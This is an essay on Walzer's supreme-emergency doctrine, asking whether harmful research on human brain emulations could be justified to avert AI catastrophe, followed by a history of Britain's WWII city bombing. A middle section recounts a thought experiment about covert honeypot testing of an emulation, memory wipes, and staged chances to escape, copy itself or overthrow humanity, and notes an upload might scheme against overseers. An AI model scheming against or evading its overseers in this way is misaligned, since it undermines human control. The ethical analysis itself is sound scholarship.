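# Supreme emergency and harmful research on brain emulations to avert AI catastrophe

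## The emergency argument and the research it might excuse

Supreme emergency is a doctrine in the ethics of war which holds that a political community facing imminent destruction may override the rights of innocent people if nothing else will save it. The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave it its best-known form in the 1970s, with the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War as his main example. Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity have proposed copying, enhancing or studying *emulations*, which are software reproductions of human brains. If an emulation is a person, some of that research would do terrible things to people. This could raise a similar question about whether researchers may harm emulated people to find a way out when AI threatens everyone.

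Nobody seems to have published a full argument that researchers may harm brain emulations to avert an AI catastrophe. The material for one is split between the literature on the ethics of war and the literature on digital minds.

### The rules of war and the exception

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, observed that people judge every war twice, first on whether the state has just reasons to fight (*jus ad bellum*) and then on whether it fights by just means (*jus in bello*). The two judgments are independent, so a country can be right to resist an invader and still commit crimes while resisting.

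The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the usual six conditions for when to fight. The war must have a just cause, a legitimate authority must wage it, and that authority must intend the just cause rather than use it as an excuse. The war must have a reasonable prospect of success, the good it achieves must outweigh the harm (proportionality), and there must be no less harmful way to achieve the cause (last resort). There are three conditions for how to fight. Soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians and intentionally attack only military targets, the harm they cause without intending it must be proportionate to the military gain, and they must use the least harmful means available.

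Proportionality and last resort involve different comparisons. You judge whether an act is proportionate by comparing it with letting the threat run its course, and whether it is necessary, as last resort requires, by comparing it with your other ways of dealing with the threat. Suppose someone is trying to kill you. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, because your own life is at stake. But if you could knock the attacker out instead, killing would be unnecessary and therefore wrong.

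Noncombatant immunity, the rule that matters most here, forbids deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, lists it among the central rules that Walzer defended, along with the separate requirement that unintended harm to civilians be proportionate. If a pilot bombs a munitions factory and foresees deaths in the houses around it, the moral question is whether those deaths are too many for what the raid achieves. Deliberately bombing the houses would violate noncombatant immunity however few people died.

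According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally think that intentionally killing innocent civilians can be permissible only in a supreme emergency. Walzer took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 while arguing for a breach of Norway's neutrality. For Walzer, the danger has to be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Even then, leaders may not attack the innocent while they have other means of fighting and winning.

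Overriding a right is different from denying that someone has it. On the traditional view, enemy soldiers have lost their right not to be attacked, so a soldier who shoots one does not wrong that person. Civilians under bombardment still have their full rights, and the leader who orders the raid overrides those rights. Anyone defending harmful experiments on emulated people would need the same kind of permission to override rights, because a person who becomes conscious in a laboratory computer has done nothing to forfeit any. Walzer was writing about states at war, so the comparison between that person and a civilian is an inference.

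### What an emulation is and how it might help

The news release *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg's description of the basic procedure for emulating a brain. Scientists take a particular brain, scan its structure in detail and build a software model of its physiology. The model has to be so faithful that, when it runs on suitable hardware, its causes and effects have essentially the same structure as the original brain's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) gives a similar definition that covers the brain's wiring, its activity, how its connections change over time and how these produce behavior. No one has yet emulated a human brain.

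A chatbot learns to imitate the text people write, but an emulation would reproduce the brain processes that produce it, so it should think and react as a person would. It would also be a computer program that people could copy, pause, speed up, edit or restore from an earlier save. Both properties make emulations attractive to people who work on AI risk, and both raise ethical problems. Sandberg asks whether emulations can suffer, when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" one, and what happens if someone kills one version but leaves others running.

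The most direct proposal is to copy people whom others already trust. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, and it may be losing ground to research that makes AI more capable. Two possible responses are to slow AI down and to make alignment researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the write-up of a dialogue, presents a third, which is to upload the researchers and "simply" run them faster. OpenAI once proposed to build an automated alignment scientist, and the uploading plan is similar, except that a mind of human origin might come with a better guarantee of decent values than a language model does. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report on a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned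 simply by being based directly on human brains," and lists better oversight of other AI systems among its possible benefits.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on whether such hopes are realistic, leaves aside whether emulations would have moral status. That is a fair way to limit the scope of a strategy memo, but someone still has to assess the moral harm.

A more ambitious idea is to enhance an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, while it keeps its original human values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives the basic reason to think this is possible. If someone scanned your brain and ran the copy at high speed, the copy would be more capable than you and might still want what you want, so a weaker and a stronger agent can in principle share nearly the same goals. The post adds that the copy might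 scheme against you if you mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to work. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that a naive copy of a human brain would have human flaws as well as strengths. They add that even a copy of someone as admirable as Gandhi might behave in unintended ways if the engineers got physical details wrong or gave it different experiences. Making an emulation smarter, rather than just faster, would presumably mean altering it, checking how the change affected its values, and going back to an earlier version whenever the result was bad.

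An emulation might also be useful as a specimen of human values, even if it did no safety work itself. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. The memo on the AI transition mentions the related idea of a "ground-truth" for human values, though as a matter for the longer term. To study these values, researchers might give an emulated person a hard choice, record the response, restore the person to the state before the choice and change one detail. Learning what someone values under pressure would require subjecting the emulated person to it.

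People at the 2023 workshop anticipated some of this. According to Foresight Institute, their main ethical concerns included failed uploads and the mistreatment of conscious emulations.

### The story of Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) give the fullest picture of what harmful research could involve. They tell the story of an emulation called Emma. In the 2030s, AI systems cause a string of catastrophes, and governments ban any AI more advanced than a model named GPT-7. The ban does not cover brain emulation. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is ready to try a human.

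The company builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers rather than from a single person's, and many of her settings begin as averages across those brains. At first her mental processing has almost no coherence, and she can hardly be said to believe or want anything. Engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, plausibly with fragmentary emotions and conscious thoughts. After about another million years of these adjustments, she thinks consistently and coherently.

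She is now intelligent enough to come under safety rules, so OpenMind has to find out what she would do if her interests conflicted with humanity's. It tests her in virtual settings without telling her. When she makes the wrong choice, the engineers erase her memory, change her parameters and test her again. They often trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, where she finds what look like chances to copy herself, modify her goals or exterminate her enemies. Even when she behaves well, they regularly erase her memory so that she has no chance to plan against them.

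The company also wants her to be useful. Emma works best when she is awake and in her prime, so the engineers roll her back to an earlier state instead of letting her sleep or decline. For office work, they find she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. For research, they develop a way for her to delegate parts of a problem to copies of herself that exist just long enough to solve them and report back.

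A largely automated process then adjusts her goals. It makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear in response to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. The engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and adjust her further until they mostly do. As an extra safeguard, they give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values.

This stage takes just under two years of calendar time but about 10 million subjective years, meaning years as the emulation experiences them. That is 125,000 human lifetimes of eighty years each. OpenMind then begins limited sales and a second round of tests, in which many copies of Emma live in sealed virtual worlds and are given staged opportunities to collude or to overthrow humanity. This round takes about 10 billion subjective years, or 125 million lifetimes. After that, OpenMind releases her to the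 public and prepares special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Throughout, it routinely deletes copies, leaving nothing of the person.

Bradley and Saad offer this story as a thought experiment, not a prediction of how a typical emulation would fare. They allow that most emulations might be destroyed too early to go through everything Emma does. They wanted a single case that contains many wrongs, and they identify ten, including wrongful creation, destruction, deception, brainwashing and confinement. Their story illustrates *harmful emulation research*, meaning experiments that make emulated people suffer, or that edit, deceive, confine or delete them, without valid consent.

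OpenMind is developing a product, however, so the story as it stands is not a supreme emergency. Suppose instead that a laboratory does the same things to Emma because AI systems elsewhere are about to cause a catastrophe and its staff believe that she is the way to prevent it. This changes both the motive and the source of the danger. In the original, much of the testing guards against a threat from Emma herself, whom the company chose to create. Bradley and Saad do consider a defense similar to the emergency argument, in which a company claims that its conduct is the lesser evil. In one version, the company says that treating Emma ethically would raise the risk of unsafe emulations disempowering humanity.

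### The argument, step by step

The argument has to assume that emulated subjects can be wronged. Some people doubt that any software could be conscious, and if they are right about emulations, there may be nobody to wrong and no need for an exception. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests of its own. At the 2023 workshop, Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety treated emulations as the easy case among possible AI minds, because they would be so much like us.

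With that assumption in place, a defender of the research could argue as follows:

1. Advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death.
2. The danger is imminent.
3. Harmful emulation research has a reasonable prospect of averting it.
4. The research is a last resort: no less wrongful means of averting the danger remains.
5. When a danger is this grave and this close, people may override the rights of the innocent if doing so has a reasonable prospect of averting it and is the last resort.
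6. Therefore, researchers may carry out harmful emulation research.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond to Walzer's two tests for a supreme emergency, which require the danger to be both serious and close. Premise 4 matches his refusal to permit attacks on the innocent while other means remain. Premise 3 comes from the ordinary conditions for going to war. Walzer himself describes a leader who wagers a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, and who can never be sure that the crime was necessary. Extending his doctrine from states at war to laboratories, as Premise 5 does, is an inference.

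The argument has no separate premise about proportionality, so premise 1 has to assume that the catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh whatever harm the research does to its subjects. That is a substantial assumption when the harm could run to billions of subjective years.

The permission in the conclusion is also strange, because Walzer thinks a leader who bombs civilians in a supreme emergency remains guilty even when the bombing is permitted. He writes that such a leader accepts "the burdens of criminality," and a researcher who relied on Walzer's doctrine would have to accept them too.

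## How Walzer's argument works

Churchill was in charge of the British navy when he wrote of a "supreme emergency." Germany depended on Swedish iron ore, and in winter its ships carried the ore down the coast of Norway, staying in neutral waters to avoid the British navy. Churchill wanted to mine those waters. In a memorandum to the Cabinet, he argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small nations, so they "must not tie our hands," and that in a supreme emergency the letter of the law must not get in the way of those who defend it.

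Walzer regards the phrase "supreme emergency" as rhetoric meant to wear down people's resistance to breaking the rules. He calls "emergency" and "crisis" cant words that prepare our minds for brutality. At the time the Allied armies had not fought a single battle, and when Britain laid the mines in April 1940 it hoped for a quick victory, much as Germany had when it invaded neutral Belgium in 1914. But he thinks the phrase also contains a serious argument that some dangers go beyond the ordinary dangers of war and may require what the rules of war forbid.

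Walzer splits any plea of necessity into a strategic claim, that the country cannot avoid defeat without this act, and a moral claim, that it must avoid this defeat. Germany's chancellor in 1914, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that invading Belgium was wrong but pleaded necessity. Walzer thinks he failed on both counts. Germany had other ways to defend its territory, and it stood to lose Alsace-Lorraine and its African colonies rather than its existence. In Walzer's view, Churchill was right about the moral claim because the Allies had to defeat Nazism, but wrong about the strategic one because Britain still had other ways to fight.

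### The two tests

Walzer's two tests for a supreme emergency, the closeness of the danger and its kind, correspond to these claims. He insists on both because people at war rarely agree about how serious a danger is and are tempted to judge by closeness alone. He quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Soldiers and politicians say their backs are to the wall whenever they are about to lose, so Walzer also asks what losing would mean. It could mean a small change to the border, heavy payments to the winner, or the exile or murder of millions.

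Walzer says Nazism passes the test of kind because it threatened everything decent in human life, and its final victory would have been "immeasurably awful." He assumes his readers agree rather than trying to prove it, and he uses Nazism as a standard for judging other claims, since wartime leaders so often describe their enemies as monsters. In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji reads him as concerned with the murderous regime the Nazis would have set up after winning, rather than with how they fought. On that reading, Britain could have been justified in bombing German cities even if the German army had obeyed every rule of war.

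Walzer does not think imperial Japan created a supreme emergency. Its rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion," and although the Allies had to defeat them, he thinks they never posed the same threat to peace and freedom as Nazi Germany.

A horrifying danger that is still far off also fails to count as a supreme emergency. To show how long leaders must keep to the rules of war, Walzer tells the story of the Duke of Sung, a Chinese ruler who in 638 BC refused to attack an enemy army while it was crossing a river, and lost the battle. Mao Zedong mocked the duke's "asinine ethics." Walzer answers that until the very last minute "we are all the Duke of Sung." Later writers disagree about how to tell when the last minute has come.

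### What leaders may do

When a danger passes both tests, leaders may do what is necessary to avert it. Walzer imagines himself in power during the war and supposes that Germany's eventual defeat would become far less likely unless Britain bombed cities. He declines to put a number on this, but he thinks that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the easier the bombing was to justify.

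Winning sooner or with fewer deaths is not a good enough reason to kill civilians. Later in the war, defenders of the raids said the bombing would shorten the fighting and save lives overall. Walzer replies that killing 278,966 civilians (a number he made up) to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths would be a "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act."

Walzer also asks who is threatening the disaster. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a way to avoid the enormous death toll of an invasion of Japan. Walzer points out that the Americans themselves were threatening to cause those deaths, by insisting on unconditional surrender and continuing to firebomb Japanese cities. The British could argue in 1940 that the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents if Britain did not bomb, whereas the Americans were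 arguing in 1945 that they themselves would do something worse if they did not use the atomic bomb. Walzer thinks the United States owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. By the same reasoning, an AI company that claimed an emergency would have to explain why it could not stop building the systems it feared, though Walzer never discusses such a case.

In *Emergency ethics*, an excerpt from his collection *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2006) adds that leaders may do whatever is militarily necessary to avoid the disaster, so long as they do not produce an even worse one. For example, a country facing massacre could not save itself by releasing a plague likely to wipe out several of its neighbors.

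Walzer says that such calculations need no great precision. A real emergency should overwhelm us, just as a jury in a capital case looks for overwhelming certainty, not a 51 percent chance of guilt. Citizens should be wary of leaders who are too easily overwhelmed, just as jurors should be wary of a colleague who becomes certain too quickly. This is sensible advice for judging whether an emergency exists, but it is less help with the limit on worse disasters, because leaders may be certain about the danger and still have little idea what their remedy will do.

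### Why the rights still stand

Churchill also relied on a different argument, that the more just your cause is, the more rules you may break. Walzer calls this the sliding scale. He rejects it because the victims' rights would have to weaken as your cause improved, and he sees no reason why they should. The Norwegians had done nothing to lose their right to stay out of the war, however good Britain's reasons for fighting. Churchill proposed to suspend the law only "for a space," but the harm to anyone killed during that time would be permanent.

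Absolutists, at the other extreme, think nobody may ever violate these rights, even to save a whole community from destruction. Walzer thinks few people can really believe that. His own maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall." Until then, the rights of the innocent keep their full force, and they still exist even when leaders override them.

Walzer calls this position "the utilitarianism of extremity." Utilitarians judge an act by the total good and harm it does, and Walzer thinks this is a bad way to make decisions in normal times because the figures are too easy to manipulate. He says the moral harm of a murder might be eight, twenty-three or seventy-seven, but there is no unit to measure it in. In war, each side exaggerates its own benefits and discounts the enemy's losses. Without rights to stop them, people begin by giving no value to the lives of enemy soldiers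 in combat, then extend this to munitions workers and everyone who supports them, until even the death of an infant looks useful because it weakens the enemy's will.

But Walzer believes that rights depend on some minimum of shared values. When a disaster threatens those deepest values, the constraints that rights impose "lose their grip" and people go back to judging by consequences. He lets rights govern normal life and consequences govern the extreme case, and admits that he cannot reconcile the two ways of thinking.

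The word "utilitarianism" may make Walzer's argument look more contradictory than it is. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, suggests talking about consequences instead. Someone who believes in rights can also care about consequences, whereas utilitarians believe that nothing else matters. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, argues that Walzer is thinking aloud about what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the conditions which make ordinary restraint workable have broken down, and is not proposing a change to the laws of war. If Waldron is right, a leader who bombed civilians could not cite Walzer to show that the raid was lawful.

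### Why the community matters

Suppose a gunman is hunting you, and you can escape only by pushing a stranger into the line of fire. Most people think you may fight the gunman, but must accept the risk of dying rather than kill someone innocent. Walzer agrees, so he has to explain why a nation may kill thousands of innocent people to save itself.

Walzer doubts that a nation is justified simply because it contains many people and might save more than it kills, since large nations would then have permissions that small ones lacked. He says instead that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable." The members of a political community share a way of life that they inherited and expect to pass on, and he counts the survival and freedom of such communities among the highest values of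 international society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes his later statement that leaders may not dirty their hands when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake."

Walzer also argues that although people may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, leaders cannot sacrifice their countrymen. This suggests that scientists who harmed emulated people merely to save their own lives would be in the same position as the person fleeing the gunman. To invoke Walzer, they would need to act for a community, perhaps with some authority to do so. This is an inference, since Walzer has only soldiers and statesmen in mind.

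Walzer extends the permission to a single threatened nation "though not without hesitation and worry," and says he may be unable to explain the difference between nations and individuals without giving communal life a kind of transcendence that he doesn't believe it has. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends the doctrine as narrow and as consistent with the value Walzer places on political community elsewhere. That helps against the charge that he contradicts himself, but readers who value communities only for the sake of their members will still want to know why a community's death should permit what a person's death does not.

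### Two defeats compared

Two hypothetical states are losing wars, and each could stop its invader only by bombing the invader's civilians. The first state has 50 million people. Its invader will take a province, demand crushing payments and install a friendlier government, and the generals expect 200,000 people to die before the fighting ends. The second state has 100,000 people. Its invader has been killing the adults and enslaving the children in every town it captures, and it will reach the last town within a week.

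Defeat is close for both states, but only the small one faces the kind of danger Walzer's argument requires. The leaders of the large state have to fight within the rules and, if that fails, surrender. The leaders of the small state may bomb, but only if they have no other way to stop the massacre. If an ally could land troops in time, they would have to rely on the ally instead. If only the number of lives mattered, the large state would have the stronger case, because bombing would save twice as many of its people. Walzer's argument instead favors the small state because a whole people would disappear there.

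It is less clear what Walzer would think of a state that was about to lose its independence permanently while its people survived. He lists the loss of independence among the things defeat can mean, but doesn't say whether it is bad enough to count as a supreme emergency. He does write about the freedom of communities as well as their survival, and he quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil's remark that some peoples have never recovered from being conquered.

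### Rawls's narrower version

The American philosopher John Rawls said that he followed Walzer on just war, but he accepted a narrower version of the exception. In *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), he writes of an exemption for "extreme crisis," and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he adopts Walzer's term, "supreme emergency."

Rawls limits who may claim the exemption. In the 1995 essay, he sets out rules for democratic peoples. In the book, he extends the exemption to all "well-ordered" societies, which include liberal democracies and what he calls decent societies. A decent society need not be democratic, but it does not attack others, respects human rights, and consults its people. In Rawls's view, a benevolent dictator's country may defend itself, but it isn't well-ordered because its people have no meaningful say in political decisions, so it apparently could not claim the exemption.

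Rawls also describes the danger differently. He gives two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win: Nazism threatened incalculable evil for civilized life everywhere, and the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. Neither is the survival of Britain as a particular community. So it is doubtful that he would let the small state in the example bomb civilians if its destruction endangered nobody else, although he never discusses such a case. Waldron likewise asks whether the stakes have to be the extinction of one society or of a whole civilization. Rawls also thinks that a democratic people might sometimes do better to accept defeat, if the enemy offered moderate terms and a decent political relationship afterward. Hitler never accepted the possibility of such a relationship.

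Rawls is also stricter about the act itself. He says Britain could justifiably have bombed Hamburg or Berlin only if it was sure of doing "some substantial good", and a doubtful marginal gain would not be enough. He adds in a footnote that the ban on torturing prisoners of war holds even then. This could be a serious obstacle to using his version to defend harmful emulation research, because much of what the engineers do to Emma looks more like torturing a captive than bombing a city. Rawls was writing only about prisoners of war, however.

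Rawls denies that applying the exemption means balancing interests. In his view, leaders have to judge whether certain objective circumstances are present, and he accepts that their judgments will sometimes differ. Medina (2024) nevertheless argues that Rawls is reasoning as a consequentialist here, judging acts by their results, and asks whether this fits with his Kantian theory of justice.

Rawls thought that people have to work out these principles well before a war begins. He writes that by 1945 the bombing of civilians had become an accepted practice, and nobody would have listened to anyone who raised the ethics of just war.

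## The British bombing of German cities

Britain bombed German cities from 1940 until the last weeks of the war in 1945. From early 1942, its main stated aim was to break the will of the cities' residents, largely by burning down their homes. Walzer thinks a supreme emergency could have justified the first part of the bombing but not the rest.

### Britain after the fall of France

In a secret paper of May 25, 1940, the heads of Britain's armed forces considered whether the country could fight on if France collapsed. They thought Germany might win by bombing the public into giving up, by cutting off supplies from overseas, or by invading. They could not promise that Britain would hold out. If German troops got firmly ashore with their vehicles, the British army would have too little equipment to drive them out.

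The paper said survival depended mainly on fighter planes, which could limit the damage from German air attacks. Bombers mattered more for winning the war later. The chiefs had no plan to beat the German army on land. They hoped that a naval blockade, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries would defeat Germany, and they saw no chance of success without American money and supplies.

The historian Sebastian Cox points out in *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality*, which reprints the paper, that some of its figures were very wrong. The chiefs estimated that Germany had 5,500 front-line aircraft, but it used about 2,800 in the Battle of Britain that summer. They also expected Germany to run short of oil by the winter, but it had captured enough aviation fuel in France and Holland to supply its whole air effort in that battle. Overestimating Germany's air strength made the danger look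 worse than it was, and underestimating its oil supply made bombing look more promising.

Churchill had become prime minister on May 10. In July he wrote to the minister in charge of aircraft production that Britain had no ally on the continent able to defeat the German army, and that the one sure path to victory was an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers." Like the chiefs, he was relying on fighters to save Britain and on bombers to defeat Germany. *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (Gilbert, 2005) also quotes his best-known statement on the subject, from September 1940: "The fighters are our salvation but the bombers alone provide the means of victory."

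### From factories to city centers

Britain at first aimed at particular targets rather than at civilians. Its orders in June 1940 required bomber crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. The Royal Air Force (RAF) tried attacking industrial sites by day, lost too many planes, and switched to flying at night, when crews often could not find a factory. In November, after a German raid on the English city of Coventry, Bomber Command, the part of the RAF that ran the campaign, received orders simply to aim at the center of a city.

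In August 1941, the government learned how badly the crews were missing their targets. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had asked a young economist named David Bensusan-Butt to study about 650 photographs from 100 raids that summer. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, it was one in ten. Of all the planes sent out, only one in five got that close, according to the history blog Combined Bomber Offensive (2015). Five miles is a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

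Churchill told Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs were going astray. Portal replied that the weather had been poor and that the report covered only a tenth of Bomber Command's flights. Britain chose targets too large to miss, rather than sending the bombers to help the navy or holding them back until crews had better equipment. Portal was already arguing that the RAF should bomb entire towns, because he thought German morale would then quickly collapse.

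A directive of February 14, 1942, made the morale of German civilians the campaign's main target. Walzer quotes the instruction to aim at built-up areas, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories." After this, nobody could call the civilian deaths a side effect of attacks on industry, and the policy directly breached noncombatant immunity. Sir Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command later that month and became the policy's most determined defender.

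Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, supplied the figures that spring. He calculated that bombing working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, citing the effects of German bombing on English cities. But according to the Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of an official air force history, closer study of those cities found that the raids had caused no panic and had cut production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 percent. An officer who had studied Bristol and decided that workers' morale was easier to break than factories admitted that he had been wrong. Portal and Harris preferred more encouraging reports from prisoners, spies and newspapers in neutral countries.

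### Cologne, Hamburg and Dresden

Harris wanted a dramatic success. On the night of March 28, 1942, he sent 234 aircraft to Lübeck, an old Baltic port that was easy to find, poorly defended and full of timber houses. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and killed 312 people. Harris said that Lübeck was "not a vital target" and that he had wanted to give his crews a taste of success. In April, four raids on Rostock destroyed most of the old town, but the aircraft factory there was back to full production within three days.

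Bomber Command still had critics in Parliament, the army and the navy, so Harris planned a bigger demonstration. On the night of May 30 he sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne, where they killed 486 people and destroyed 13,000 homes. In August Churchill visited Stalin and told him that Britain was ready, if need be, to shatter "almost every dwelling in almost every German city."

The raids on Hamburg in late July and early August 1943 were far deadlier. They caused a firestorm, in which many separate fires produce a violent wind that feeds them, and firefighters can do almost nothing. Most people had no proper bomb shelter and hid in basements, where many died. German estimates at the time ranged from 60,000 to 100,000 dead, though later research suggests about 40,000. A month before the Hamburg raids, Churchill had watched a film of the bombing of Wuppertal and asked, "Are we beasts?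 Are we taking this too far?"

British and American bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945, less than three months before Germany surrendered. Gilbert says the Soviet Union had asked for a raid to delay German troops on their way to the eastern front. Walzer gives a death toll of about 100,000, but historians now think it was about 25,000. On March 28 Churchill wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts."

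After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government inquiry with more than a thousand staff, examined the results on the ground. It estimated that British and American bombing had killed at least 305,000 people in Germany, wounded 780,000 and made 7.5 million homeless. The campaign was also extremely dangerous for the crews, and about 55,500 men of Bomber Command died.

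### What the bombing achieved

The Survey found that the city raids before the autumn of 1944 "did not substantially affect the course of German war production." Arms production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942. The investigators studied ten bombed cities closely and found that output fell after a raid but largely recovered within a few weeks. The bombers hit city centers, while most factories stood on the outskirts. Many factories also had spare machines and ran only one shift a day, and Germany could use large numbers of foreign workers, many of them forced laborers, to clear rubble and make repairs.

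The bombing did hurt morale, as Portal and Cherwell had predicted. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey concluded that they would have voted to end the war long before the surrender if they could. But Germany was a police state, which in 1944 arrested one German in every thousand for a political offense. Most workers kept going to work, and low morale did not stop the war, though Portal and Cherwell had expected it to.

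Attacks on oil and transport did much more. In 1944 the Allies began bombing the plants that made fuel from coal, and went back each time the Germans repaired them. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. The Survey calls the attack on railways and canals the decisive blow to the German economy. But Britain could not have made these attacks in 1941, because they depended on a much larger force, better navigation and the defeat of the German fighters.

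The case that city bombing helped rests largely on its indirect effects. Bashow (2024), in *Soldiers Blue*, complains that critics have long played down the direct benefits and thinks the indirect ones may be even more important. Gilbert writes that by June 1942 British raids were keeping half of Germany's fighter strength away from the eastern front. In 1943 the raids on the Ruhr forced Germany to assign 100,000 men to repair work and to double its anti-aircraft defenses. Germany also had to build more fighters and fewer bombers, which Churchill later called the beginning of the German air force's defeat.

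The bombing of Hamburg also frightened the German leadership. Speer warned Hitler that more attacks like it might end the war quickly. The Survey itself says that the much heavier city raids from the autumn of 1944 had a significant effect on production, although it could not measure how much because so much else was going wrong in Germany by then.

These benefits were real, but most of them did not depend on killing civilians. Germany would also have had to keep fighters and guns at home if the RAF had attacked its factories and railways instead. In 1942 this alternative was mostly theoretical, because the crews could hit nothing smaller than a city. By late 1944 the RAF was attacking industrial targets with considerable success. So the indirect effects are a better defense of the bombing in 1942, when the Soviet Union badly needed help, than of the much deadlier later raids.

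### The campaign at four dates

Everyone in this dispute accepts that Nazism was the kind of danger that could create a supreme emergency. But how close Britain was to defeat, what alternatives it had to bombing cities, and how likely the bombing was to succeed all changed a good deal during the war.

| Date | How close defeat was | What else Britain could do | What bombing cities could achieve |
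|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 | Germany had failed to win control of the air, but air raids and submarines might still wear Britain down | Defend itself, blockade Germany, bomb ports and shipping, and seek American help. It had no means of invading Europe | Very little, since the force was small and rarely found its targets |
| Late 1941 | Invasion was unlikely while Germany was fighting the Soviet Union, but a Soviet collapse could have revived the threat | Protect shipping and supply the Soviet Union, and from December fight alongside the United States | Little, as the photographs had shown |
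| Mid-1942 | Britain faced heavy shipping losses, and Germany was advancing in southern Russia | Use more bombers against submarines and prepare an invasion with the Americans | Burn large districts and keep German fighters in the west, without stopping production |
| Early 1945 | Britain was in no danger of defeat | Let the armies finish the war and keep bombing oil plants and railways | Kill a great many people for little military gain |

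The case seems to fall short on at least one count at each of these dates. Britain had the fewest alternatives in late 1940, when its bombers could do almost nothing to German cities. It no longer needed to destroy cities by 1945, when its bombers could do so in a night.

### Was it a supreme emergency?

Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940, after the defeat of France, to the summer of 1942. He takes the end date from Churchill, who said in July 1942 that Britain had planned to win by bombing when it was fighting alone, but that Soviet victories and American help had since opened other possibilities. Walzer thinks the RAF should then have gone back to attacking only military targets. In his view, "the greater number by far" of the German civilians killed in the terror bombing died without moral reason.

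The figures support him on when the killing happened. The Survey compares the RAF's 16,000 tons of bombs in 1940 and 46,000 in 1941 with 676,000 in 1944. German records, which the Survey considered too low, list 250,253 deaths from air attack between January 1943 and January 1945. That is more than four-fifths of the Survey's minimum estimate for the whole war, and it excludes Dresden. American raids caused some of these deaths, but British raids caused most of the destruction of German cities.

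Even if the emergency lasted into early 1943, later than Walzer says, it was over before the Hamburg firestorm. You could argue for the later date because the German army was advancing toward the oil fields of the Caucasus in July 1942, and the submarine campaign against Allied shipping peaked that November and December. But the danger from submarines was a reason to use the bombers at sea, and two leading scientific advisers, Sir Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, argued for using more of them there.

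In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy accepts that Britain was in a supreme emergency in 1940 but denies that this justified bombing cities. He says it is "utterly untrue" that Britain stood alone, because it had considerable help from Australia, Canada, India and resistance fighters in Europe. This correction is fair and gives some reason to think Britain could have held out. But none of these allies could have defeated the German army in Europe, which was the problem Churchill wanted bombers to solve.

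The threat of invasion had also faded by the time Britain adopted the policy. According to *Winston Churchill, 18 June 1940* (2010), a post on the blog The Days of Glory, a 1940 memorandum shows that Alfred Jodl, one of Hitler's senior generals, wanted a landing only as a final blow, after Britain's economy and air force had failed. The Survey reports that Hitler decided that autumn to attack the Soviet Union and deal with Britain afterward if necessary. British leaders did not have these documents, so they could reasonably have gone on fearing an invasion for some time. But by February 1942, when they made civilian morale the main target, the German army had been fighting in the Soviet Union for eight months.

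When defeat seemed closest, British leaders used their bombers against military targets, which did more for Britain's survival than bombing a city could. In the summer of 1940 Churchill wanted them to attack the ships and barges Germany was gathering for an invasion, and he put up with criticism in Parliament for cutting back the raids on Germany. Cox says that Bomber Command sank 10 to 12 percent of the barges. From April to June 1941, when submarines threatened Britain's supplies, most of the bombers went to the Battle of the Atlantic.

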